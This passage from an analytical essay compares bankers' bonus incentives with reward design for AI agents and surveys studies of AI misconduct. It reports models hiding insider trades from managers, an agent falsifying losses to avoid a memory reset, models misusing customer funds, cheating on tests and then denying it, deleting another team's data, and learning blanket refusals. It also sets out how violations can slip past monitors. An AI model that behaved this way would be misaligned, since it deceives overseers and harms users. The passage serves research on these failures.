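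A small budget can also make an agent too cautious. If many rounds remain, the assistant would lose all its future rewards by failing, so it keeps asking questions until satisfaction has built up. With a large enough budget, it gives the moderate answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved general versions of these results. The agent's behaviour resembles that of the hedge funds that cut their risk early in a losing year and increased it towards the end.

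They also tested five AI models on a simple game. The player starts with $1 and chooses in each round between a certain dollar and a coin toss that wins or loses $10. The game ends if the money runs out. With three rounds, a player who starts with the coin toss ends with $6.88 on average, and one who starts with the certain dollar ends with $6.50. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length before answering, chose the coin toss when told to take their time and the certain dollar when told to answer quickly. The two models without this ability chose the certain dollar. With ten rounds, all five models chose the certain dollar.

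In this test, more reasoning made the models more likely to take advantage of a cap on their losses, the kind of effect Hanson had not found in the agency literature. But the test was small and informal, and the prompt told the models to maximise their returns under rules that ended the game at zero, so it does not show that they would exploit a client in the same way.

The theory assumes an agent that knows every probability and plans perfectly. It also assumes that the principal keeps losing after the agent's losses have stopped. That would be true of a trading system whose account closes at zero while its owner still owes money, but not of an assistant whose worst answer only ends a conversation.

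### Catastrophe through competence

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how much information a designer must give a very capable agent to keep it safe. Their agent understands its environment completely and chooses whatever policy scores best on a measure the designer fixed in advance. The measure is consequentialist, meaning it scores only the outcome, not how the agent achieved it.

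They define a catastrophe as a result below some threshold between two baselines, which makes it worse than the agent doing nothing useful. The higher baseline is an agent that knows nothing, which is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The lower baseline is a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary objective, which might rearrange the world in ways that leave little of what people value.

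One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. The utility company scores it partly on the number of power outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The trader who sells default insurance also improves measured results by taking on the risk of a rare, large loss. An incompetent agent would be safer because engineers would reject its code.

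The main theorem gives the least information that a safe measure must contain. Let V be the safety threshold, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1. Let q be the average value of the result when a capable agent pursues the best objective anyone could choose without information, plus half its standard deviation. Finally, take the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments, and let p be the highest such chance for any outcome. If the agent's average result is at least V, the measure must contain at least

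(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. The part in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

The theorem depends on three conditions.

- The values of different outcomes are independent of one another and come from the same probability distribution.
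- Those values are also independent of which outcomes the agent can attain.
- The designer sets the measure without separate knowledge of the environment.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But if V is 0.5, q is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the formula gives a minimum of about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are an extraordinarily small share of all possible outcomes, or if p is far smaller than one in a million.

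The first condition is very strong. It implies that an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues also proved a version in which the designer can sort outcomes into groups and describe a whole group at once, but the groups must still be independent. They argue that the list would remain very long, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The second condition is questionable too, since people mostly value things they have encountered, and those are attainable by definition.

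Despite these limitations, the model fills a gap that Carlier and Davidson found in the economic literature, where the principal nearly always knows every action the agent could take. The grid's designer could penalise the loosening of safety limits once they had thought of it, but in this model there are too many other possible failures to list in advance.

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the designer provides, an agent that optimises some measure up to some limit will do better than an agent that knows nothing. This holds as long as some of the best policies available without information turn out better than others. For example, stopping the content recommender at its middle stage would have given the highest true value. Developers already limit optimisation by ending training early or by keeping a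 model close to an earlier version of itself, but the proof does not show how much to limit it.

It is uncertain how far the theorem applies to today's AI systems. Marklund and colleagues write that their results cover any objective that modern AI development produces. But developers often stop training early and release a model with fixed parameters, which does not explicitly optimise the measure. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model would behave as if it did.

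### Violations that nobody notices

A trader with no skill cannot expect to beat the benchmark by honest trading, and an AI agent may similarly face a task that honest work cannot complete. Suppose breaking a rule would complete the task and earn 10 points, and a monitor catches one violation in ten.

| Choice and consequence | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Fail honestly | 0 | 0 |
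| Break the rule and, if caught, lose the reward | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Break the rule and, if caught, keep the reward but pay a fine of 50 | 10 − 0.1 × 50 | 5 |
| Break the rule and, if caught, keep the reward but pay a fine of 150 | 10 − 0.1 × 150 | −5 |

If G is the reward, p the chance of being caught and F the fine, a violator who keeps the reward even when caught gains on average whenever G is greater than pF. With a reward of 10 and a 10 percent chance of being caught, the fine must exceed 100 to deter the violation. If the violator loses the reward when caught, a fine above 90 is enough. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) applies this second rule to audits, with a penalty of at least 9 times the gain if the audit catches 10 percent of violations and 19 times if it catches 5 percent.

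Losing the reward is a weak deterrent on its own. Even if the monitor caught 90 percent of violations, breaking the rule would still be worth 1 point. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) proves this more generally for tasks with no authorised solution. If stopping earns nothing, the attempt itself doesn't reduce the payoff, and being caught only forfeits the reward, then breaking the rule is better than stopping unless detection is certain.

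Honest work is more attractive when it might succeed. With a 60 percent chance of success it is worth 6 points, which is more than a violation with a fine of 50 but less than one that risks only the reward. This is consistent with *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), which found that penalties can restore honest effort on tasks an AI system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, a penalty may replace open cheating with concealed cheating. A larger fine makes violations less attractive, but it also gives the agent more reason to avoid being caught. In the example, an agent that is caught loses 10 points if it forfeits only the reward and 150 points under the largest fine.

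Hochberg also found that withdrawing the reward for cheating, or rewarding honest reports that a task cannot be solved, does not always favour concealment. In the table, a reward of 6 for such a report would make honesty better than a violation with a fine of 50.

Training can favour violations even if the agent doesn't calculate any of this. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy that always follows a rule with a conditional policy that follows it only where a violation would be noticed. Suppose each completed task earns 10 points, and honest work can complete 95 out of 100 tasks. Both policies earn 950 points on those 95. On the other five, the policy that always complies earns nothing, while the conditional policy earns 10 points on each task where the monitor would miss a violation. If the monitor misses nine in ten violations, the conditional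 policy earns an average of 45 points more, so training makes it more likely.

The fine doesn't appear in this comparison because an agent following the conditional policy never pays it. No fine can therefore deter an agent that always knows when it would be caught, though a fine of 150 deters one that cannot tell. Real agents presumably fall between these two cases.

Baum and colleagues call the strength of the reward for completing a task "goal pressure". Developers need some of it, because without it agents would give up on tasks they could complete honestly. The argument establishes only the direction of training's effect, and the size depends on how often success requires an unnoticed violation. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards simple policies would favour always complying.

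Baum and colleagues also argue that reward can teach a norm only as a price. Many drivers treat a speeding fine as a price, whereas a norm against fraud is supposed to exclude profit as a reason to commit it. A price can fail to deter violations even when detection is certain. If a violation earns 200 points and the fine is 150, the violator still gains 50. The argument is weakest in its step from the reward to the trained model. Baum and colleagues accept that something firmer than a price might emerge inside a model, though nothing in the reward selects for it. They also note that training on demonstrations, or on documents that explain norms, attaches no price to violations.

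*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) extends the incentive argument to how an agent interprets its instructions. When violations increase reward, training can favour agents that treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the developer wants. It can also favour motivated reasoning towards convenient conclusions, even if nobody scores the reasoning itself. The Indian loan officers who gave higher ratings under the origination bonus may be a human parallel. Baum concludes that better monitors would help but would not remove the incentive, and that further training could make an agent less safe by improving its ability to avoid detection.

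Gans and Holden are more optimistic about penalties. A person can pay only what they own, but a developer writes the agent's objective and can set a fine of any size. The fine also ties up no money, so it avoids the problem that made deposits useless in Foster and Young's model. Gans and Holden proved that with large enough fines, even rare random audits can deter every type of agent, provided that evidence of a violation survives and the agent can't learn in advance what the auditor will check. If an agent can destroy the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no fine is large enough to deter every type.

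Baum and colleagues agree that random audits make it harder for an agent to tell when it would be caught, but object that a large enough gain could still outweigh the expected fine. The developer would have to base the fine on the largest possible gain, even if that gain never arose in training.

The agent's score must also be able to fall far enough for the fine to matter. If the lowest possible score in the example were −40, a fine of 150 would have the same effect as a fine of 50, and the violation would still be worth 5 points.

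## What AI systems have done under similar incentives

The formal models assume that agents calculate their payoffs or that training has the same effect. Researchers have also observed how language models behave in jobs like the trader's. In the closest early parallel, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a simulated job as a stock trader and published the results in 2023 as *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. This is the experiment Levine compared with bank scandals.

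### An inside tip

*AI Decides to Engage in Insider Trading* (Schneier, 2023) describes an experiment that put GPT-4 under pressure in three ways. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter. GPT-4 then looked for promising trades with low or medium risk and found none, and a colleague predicted a general fall in the market. Another employee then gave it inside information that would make one trade very profitable, but pointed out that management would not approve.

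In the basic version, GPT-4 made the trade about three quarters of the time. When it did, it hid the real reason in its report to its manager about nine times out of ten, and it usually kept lying when the manager asked directly. It used the tip less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or described a higher risk of being caught.

The GPT-4 trading experiment is good evidence that a model can conceal misconduct without being told to. It is weaker evidence about asymmetric reward, because GPT-4 received no bonus and the researchers did not train it on the results of its trades. The trade did have a hidden downside, because its illegality did not reduce the portfolio's measured profit. But with the tip, GPT-4 could expect a large gain at little financial risk, so the experiment did not test whether it would accept a small chance of a ruinous loss.

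One reader of Schneier's post compared GPT-4 to an actor improvising a part, suggesting that it had been trained on many stories about crooked traders and produced another. That may explain the behaviour, but a bank that had given the model a real trading account would still have reason to worry. The explanation also makes the rates hard to apply elsewhere, since a model might behave differently in a less dramatic setting.

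*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) describes a later agent that also hid a bad result. The agent managed a simulated portfolio that had fallen 6.12 percent from its peak, and a fall of more than 5 percent would trigger a reset that erased its memory. It tried to silence the alerts, failed, and then reported a fall of 3.02 percent, although it had acknowledged a high risk of fraud in its written reasoning. This is a single illustrative run, and the scenario supplied a command whose name openly described deception, so the example does not show how often agents would do this unprompted.

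### Customers' money and a failing firm

A trader who is about to lose everything has a reason to gamble with other people's money. *Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve language models in this position, using a scenario based on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Each model played the head of a firm that held $300,000 of its customers' money. The firm's trading division could not repay a $150,000 loan due the next day, and asked to borrow the same amount from customers' accounts to try to recover by trading. The model could refuse, send half the amount or send all of it.

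Under its instructions, the model could use customers' money only for customers' orders. It also had to maximise the firm's revenue over the firm's lifetime, and revenue would stop if the firm closed. Suppose the firm's future revenue is worth $500,000, and the trades have a 20 percent chance of saving it and otherwise lose all $150,000 of the customers' money. Approving the trades is then worth $100,000 more to the firm, on average, than refusing them. Customers lose $120,000 on average, but the stated objective doesn't include that loss. The scenario therefore tests asymmetric reward and hidden cost together.

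When given no further information, the twelve models misused customers' money at rates ranging from 10 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview to 100 percent for its GPT-4o. Nine of them did so at least 75 percent of the time. Many treated the breach of trust as one more risk to weigh against the possible profit, and only o1-preview correctly applied the legal duty to look after customers' money.

The researchers then varied seven features of the prompt in every combination, running nearly 55,000 simulations for each AI model. They used a statistical model to estimate the following chances of misuse when one feature changes at a time.

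| Information added to the prompt | o1-preview | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 38% | 96% |
| The firm's head is averse to risk | 4% | 28% | 90% |
| The market offers few chances to profit | 5% | 2% | 67% |
| The law sets severe penalties for misuse | 1% | 9% | 81% |
| Internal auditors may ask for an explanation | 6% | 42% | 95% |
| The request is for $270,000 | 7% | 31% | 93% |

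All three models responded to incentives as economists would expect, except that the possibility of an audit made GPT-4 Turbo slightly more likely to misuse the money. It also raised o3-mini's rate of misuse from 87 to 92 percent. Biancotti and colleagues suggest that most models treated an audit as a review of lost profits rather than of misconduct. If so, telling an agent that someone will check its work may increase the pressure to show a gain.

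The last line of the table slightly weakens the comparison with traders. The trader in Taleb and Sandis's model has no financial reason to care how large the loss is, but every AI model was less willing to approve the larger request. However, sending $270,000 would also leave the firm with little cash to pay customers who wanted to withdraw, so the AI models may have been protecting the firm.

These results give some support to Hanson's argument that smarter agents need not be worse. Misuse was not significantly related to models' scores on a standard test of knowledge and problem-solving. But more capable models responded more strongly to the incentives in the prompt, which could make them better or worse depending on the incentives.

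The results have some weaknesses. Biancotti and colleagues adjusted the wording while testing it on GPT-4o mini until most of the features had the effects they expected, so that model's responses are not independent evidence. The other models mostly responded in the same way, which is more convincing. All twelve models date from January 2025 or earlier. In a forum post about *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a co-author wrote that the team had not yet studied deception. The firm was already failing and the danger to customers was in plain view, so the scenario tested gambling for resurrection, not the risk of a rare catastrophe.

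### Leverage set by a slider

Most trading is routine, unlike the crises that models face in simulated jobs. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents that members of the public configured and ran over about six months. In the first, 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. In the second, between 500 and 599 agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and allow high leverage. Most of the second fleet used paper accounts, with $10,000 of imaginary money and live prices. Users set risk, trading frequency and other features on sliders from 1 to 5, and could add written instructions.

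Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 of the second fleet's closed positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had been moving in the previous 24 hours.

| | Calmest group | Most volatile group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of hourly price changes | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Share of positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

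Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile of these six groups as in the calmest, but median leverage was 5 in all of them. An exchange forcibly closes, or liquidates, a position when losses have used up most of the money backing it. With leverage of 5, a 20 percent fall in the price uses up all of that money. If hourly price changes are independent, a typical daily move is about 1.5 percent in the calmest group and 8.6 percent in the most volatile. A 20 percent fall is therefore about 13 times a typical daily move in the calmest group, but only a little more than twice a typical move in the most volatile.

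The agents' settings largely explain their leverage. Leverage rose by about 0.4 with each step up on the risk slider, and agents whose users named a figure in writing followed it closely. Users chose their own settings, so the slider may not have caused all of the difference. The agents also kept their leverage unchanged when markets were volatile. A trader with a bonus like a call option gains from volatility and would look for more of it, while one who feared liquidation would cut leverage. The agents' behavior looks more like the result of a fixed setting that nobody had connected to market conditions than like greed.

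Other results suggest that the surrounding software influenced the agents' behavior. The agents saw a list of the three assets that had gained most, and they chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. The sliders limited the effect of written instructions in the first fleet, but written instructions often overrode the frequency slider in the second.

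The fleets are therefore evidence that costs can be hidden without an asymmetric reward. Setting the risk slider to 3 mainly fixes the leverage, though a user may think it fixes the risk. The agents received no bonus, and Barton and colleagues did not find that the agents concealed their leverage. In 45 percent of the turns in which they opened a position, agents stated how far the price could move before liquidation. They still chose the same size of position, and the exchange liquidated 5.8 percent of these positions compared with 1.2 percent of the others. The agents could state a risk without acting on it, like the coding agent that can describe the danger of skipping a backup.

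The 205 liquidations were 3.2 percent of all positions but accounted for 74 percent of gross losses. More than three fifths of the liquidations came from agents that bought whatever was rising and traded at the highest frequency setting, a combination that made up about 11 percent of positions. Barton and colleagues estimate that automatically closing each position after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, mostly by preventing liquidations. Even the best exit rule they tested would not have made the fleet profitable.

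This resembles tail risk on a small scale, but a 3 percent chance of losing the money behind one position is neither rare nor catastrophic. The users also had no long run of profits to reassure them. Between June 8 and July 26, the second fleet lost about $217,000, most of it in imaginary money. Over four days in mid-August, its agents made a profit on 41 percent of completed trades, compared with 50 percent for human retail traders. The fleets' results therefore can't show whether people would tolerate an agent that earned steady profits by risking a disaster.

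### Shortcuts that models do not mention

Cheating may leave no trace, unlike leverage, which appears in the account records. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden code. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke the rules. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, but it could miss cases, so AISI treated the resulting rates as minimums.

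All five models cheated at least occasionally. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 tests, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not targets, and probed the testing software for leaked answers. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying and wrote code that contacted an outside internet service and set off a security alert. Its position resembled that of the agent in Gans and Holden's model, who can succeed only by breaking a rule.

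*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit cheating when the researchers asked. Some had recognised the rules at the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. A false denial conceals misconduct whatever its cause, but AISI cautioned that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive. AISI's staff check runs by hand before publishing capability results, so the principal in these tests was looking for cheating, and the results are no evidence about whether principals tolerate it.

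Training can also make misconduct harder to see. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but still cheated often, so anyone who counted only the cheating visible there would have overestimated the improvement. Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

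This is the most direct evidence here that a reward can produce concealment, because the penalty changed the model through training. It also fits Hochberg's finding that a penalty may replace open cheating with hidden cheating. Training could have reduced mentions of shortcuts more than the shortcuts themselves, without the model deciding to hide anything. The experiment covered only coding tasks, so the balance between open and hidden cheating might differ with other tasks or penalties. The shortcuts were also far more common than the failures that matter most in the trader's case.

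Concealment also occurs outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and engaged in some form of deception. The list cannot show how common such behaviour is, because it contains only incidents that somebody noticed and documented. It probably misses the best-hidden ones and leaves out the many tasks that went well.

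### How much models differ

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

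| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal gives an example close to the trader's case. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent met its target by harming a team whose losses did not count towards that target, and the lack of a report made the harm harder to find.

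The range of results suggests that strong optimisation does not inevitably produce this behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models, cheated least, and Google's two models differed almost eightfold in how much they cheated. The tracker does not show which differences in training were responsible, and a model's score may be low partly because the graders missed some of its shortcuts.

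Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reported, alongside the results, the view that cheating on small tasks may be a warning about larger ones. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions some support for this view, Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But a low rate of cheating on small tasks doesn't rule out larger problems. A model that cheats 0.8 percent of the time across 25 kinds of task could still contain a fault that appears once in a million tasks, and this test is far too small to find it. AISI also warned, according to The Decoder, that a constant rate of cheating could do more harm as models become more capable.

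### When harmful choices do not pay

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which, unlike in the trader's case, the harmful strategy was not the profitable one. Ten language models chose internet memes to post to online communities and earned "karma", a score based on readers' votes. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those containing slurs or calls for violence. The simulation removed 30 percent of harmful posts and deducted karma for each removal. The models were told that posts could be removed, but not how the payoffs worked.

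The published parameters give these payoffs for memes of average popularity, posted to the most suitable community.

| Meme | Karma if it stays up | Karma if removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | 4,542 | – | 4,542 |
| Harmful | 5,100 | −3,400 | 2,550 |

Choosing the harmful meme is like selling disaster insurance too cheaply, since it does better in most rounds but worse on average. But here the disaster happens often, and the agent bears the loss. When the ten models competed, the three that chose harmful memes least often took the top three places. The two that chose them most often, both from Google's Gemma family, finished last. For two of the top three, the average gain per round was more than twice its standard deviation, while for the Gemma models it was about a third, so the harmful strategy brought lower and less steady returns.

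This is evidence against assuming that an agent must give up good conduct to get results. However, the designers set the payoffs, so the experiment can't show that harm is unprofitable elsewhere. Sakib and colleagues calculated that in a typical event, a harmful meme would become competitive if the chance of removal fell below about 9 percent. The trader's chance of disaster is lower than that, at 5 percent. In 39 of the 98 events, though, the harmful meme would have been the worse choice even with no removals.

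The study also unintentionally shows how a measure can hide losses. In the single-player version, Sakib and colleagues calculated a score like the Sharpe ratio but left out every round with a removal. Under pressure to survive, Qwen3-235B chose harmful memes 58 percent of the time, up from 31 percent. Its total return fell from 286 to 47 percent, but its score rose from 1.28 to 1.98. An investor would make the same mistake by judging the trader only on the years without a default.

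Pressure increased harmful choices in all ten models, by an average of 15 percentage points. The researchers then tested parts of the pressure separately on three models. Telling a model to pursue karma aggressively had no clear effect (an estimated change of −2 points, with a range from −12 to +8). A rule that eliminated any agent that missed its target raised harmful choices by 9 points, even when the rule was worded calmly. That rule put the models in a position closer to a failing bank's than to a successful trader's. The result suggests that, under asymmetric reward, the threat of losing everything can matter more than the promise of a larger gain.

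Models also acknowledged harm less often under pressure. They called 88 percent of 92 memes harmful when they saw them outside the market, but raised a concern about only 53 percent of the same memes inside it. When three models advised a client instead of playing for themselves, they mentioned the risk more often, by 13 points on average, but also recommended harmful memes 9 points more often. Sakib and colleagues counted these concerns with a list of words such as "offensive" and "risky", so the drop is a change in what the models wrote and may not mean that they were hiding what they recognised.

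Penalties did little to deter the models. They chose harmful memes 63 percent of the time after a removal and 35 percent after a round without one, but this comparison is misleading because the models that post the most harmful memes also have the most memes removed. In a better test, raising the stated chance of removal from 30 to 50 percent did not reduce harmful choices. Lowering it to 20 percent made little difference to models without pressure, but raised harmful choices by 8 to 17 percentage points in models that were trying to survive. Sakib and colleagues did not run the market with removals as rare as the trader's disaster, and the models were not trained on the results, so they had no chance to learn which choices worked best.

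## Remedies from finance and their counterparts in AI training

Sakib and colleagues only told their models about penalties, but a developer can build them into training, much as regulators rewrote the rules on bankers' pay after 2008.

### Later payment

A bank can cancel the unpaid part of a deferred bonus if losses appear (malus), or take back what it has already paid (clawback). In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, published principles meant to discourage short-term bonuses. Under rules Britain later imposed, bankers waited three to seven years for deferred bonuses, and banks could claw back pay for seven to ten years (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*). At Barclays, the rules covered 1,746 employees.

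Britain has since loosened the deferral rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) set a single four-year minimum deferral period for all "material risk takers", the staff whose work can seriously affect a bank's risk. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025), better-paid senior managers previously had to wait up to seven years, plus up to a year before they could sell shares. The new rules also reduce how much of a large bonus banks must defer. For a £1 million bonus, the minimum falls from £600,000 to £468,000. The changes took effect in October 2025 and apply in full to performance years that began in 2026.

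The regulator defended the four-year period with its own analysis of how long the bad results of risk-taking take to surface. Banks had discovered 70 percent of them within four years, but less than half within three. Those figures exclude damage that nobody has found yet. They also measure delays in discovery, whereas the trader who sells default insurance relies on defaults being rare. With a 5 percent chance of default each year, there is an 81 percent chance that four years pass without one.

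Suppose a bank applies the new rules to that trader, who earns a $600,000 bonus each year. It holds back 40 percent of each bonus and pays that part out in equal installments over four years. If the default comes after ten good years, $600,000 of the trader's $6 million is still unpaid, and the bank can cancel it. The trader keeps the other $5.4 million unless the bank claws some of it back, which works only if the trader still has the money.

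Banks can also change the parts of a contract that the rules don't cover. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that shareholders who want risk can raise salaries or bonuses to compensate bankers for delayed pay. Deferral discourages risk only if it makes risky conduct more expensive to reward than careful conduct. In their model, it does so reliably when the delay is moderate and the bankers have good offers elsewhere, but a long enough delay always backfires. They would first require banks to raise more of their funding from shareholders, so that the shareholders want less risk.

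Evidence from Britain fits this concern about pay. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) tracked staff at six large UK banks between 2014 and 2019. According to their summary on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, deferral may have raised bankers' total pay. A separate EU rule capping bonuses at one or two times salary shifted pay from bonuses to salaries without reducing the total.

Britain dropped that cap in October 2023. *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarizes a study by David De Angelis and three colleagues that compared UK banks with EU banks after the change. UK banks increased their leverage and their exposure to the overall market, but their tail risk did not rise significantly. This is weak evidence about traders, because the ratio of bonuses to salaries rose by 76 percent for top managers but did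 not change for anyone below them. The period since the change is also short for detecting a rare disaster.

Laboratory experiments suggest that competition can weaken such rules. Harris, Tanaka and Soane tested 253 people and found that a bonus cap and a malus both reduced risk-taking when pay depended on a participant's own results. The effect was much weaker when pay depended on beating others. However, participants did take less risk when nobody received a bonus unless the team avoided a loss. *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which limits on bonuses also lost much of their effect when people had to reach a high target to earn one.

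American regulators have never finished their own rules on incentive pay, which Congress told six agencies in 2010 to write jointly by April 2011. According to the law firm Skadden (2024), a 2024 proposal would have let banks recover some pay for at least seven years after it vested if misconduct had seriously harmed the bank. Only four of the six agencies backed it, and one of them, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew its support in March 2025, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, urged the agencies to finish the rules, but the auditors had recorded no new rule as of March 2026.

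The same auditors studied three American banks that failed in early 2023. Incentive pay made up a median of 86 percent of their executives' compensation, compared with 83 percent at similar banks that survived. Every package already included features meant to limit risk. Differences in pay therefore explain little about why the three banks failed.

The AI counterpart of deferral is to score a model on later outcomes. A developer could wait a month before scoring a piece of code and check whether it still worked. That would catch faults that appear late but reliably. It would also slow training and make it harder to tell which of the model's many actions led to the result. Waiting does not help if the disaster comes after scoring ends. Clawback has no close counterpart, because correcting a score does not undo its effect on the model, so the developer has to train the model again.

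However, a developer can make disasters more common in training, which no bank can do. In the earlier example, skipping a backup gained an agent 0.01 points per task and destroyed a customer's data once in a million tasks. Suppose the developer makes the database fail in one simulated task out of 20. An agent without a backup then loses up to a full point per failure, or up to 0.05 points per task on average, so training favours the backup. This works for disasters that the developer has imagined and can simulate convincingly.

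### Charging for wrong answers

The Indian loan officers chose loans more carefully when a bad one cost them money. Most tests of language models have no comparable penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that this scoring is part of the reason models make confident false statements.

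OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a widely used chatbot that gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, all wrong. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so on average it still scores better than a blank when wrong answers aren't penalized. The trader's bonus similarly rewards success without penalizing failure.

Kalai and colleagues traced the first errors to the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, when it cannot always separate true statements from false ones. Later training and testing reward guessing. The researchers wanted testers to change how the main existing tests are scored, because a new test for false statements would have little influence while those tests still rewarded guessing. *Nature* published a version of the work in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

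Charging for wrong answers can remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with a probability p of being right can expect to score

p − k(1 − p)

if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). A tester who wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above t should therefore set

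k = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence required | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 |
| 75 percent | 3 |
| 90 percent | 9 |
| 99 percent | 99 |
| 99.9999 percent | 999,999 |

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the expected score from answering is 0.2 points for a model that is 80 percent sure and −0.2 for one that is 70 percent sure. An agent that should act only when the chance of disaster is below one in a million needs a penalty almost a million times the reward.

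The rule works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule: when the required confidence is 85 percent, a correct answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85. It notes that such a rule provides an incentive but does not ensure that the model's estimate is accurate. A fund manager who trusts a mistaken credit rating has the same problem, and a larger penalty would not make the rating more accurate.

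Penalties can also teach a model to stop answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes how this happens when a model would lose points on average by answering everything. Training pushes it towards refusing every question, including ones it could answer correctly. Its average score rises from below zero to zero, which looks to the developer like steady improvement. Within ten training steps, language models in the experiments began refusing questions they could still solve. The proposed fix is to make the model always answer and state its confidence during training, reward it for stating that confidence accurately, and withhold doubtful answers only after training.

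Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, tried changing the rewards during training, out of concern about the checker as well as the model it checks. In their theory, a solver gains something by misbehaving, and an auditor loses some reward each time it checks. Suppose the solver gains 2 points by misbehaving and loses 10 if caught. The two are in balance only if the auditor checks 20 percent of the time. If the penalty rises to 40 points, the auditor checks 5 percent of the time and the solver misbehaves as often as before, because its rate of misbehaviour in this balance depends only on the auditor's rewards. A bank's controllers might likewise check less often after the bank starts punishing its traders more heavily.

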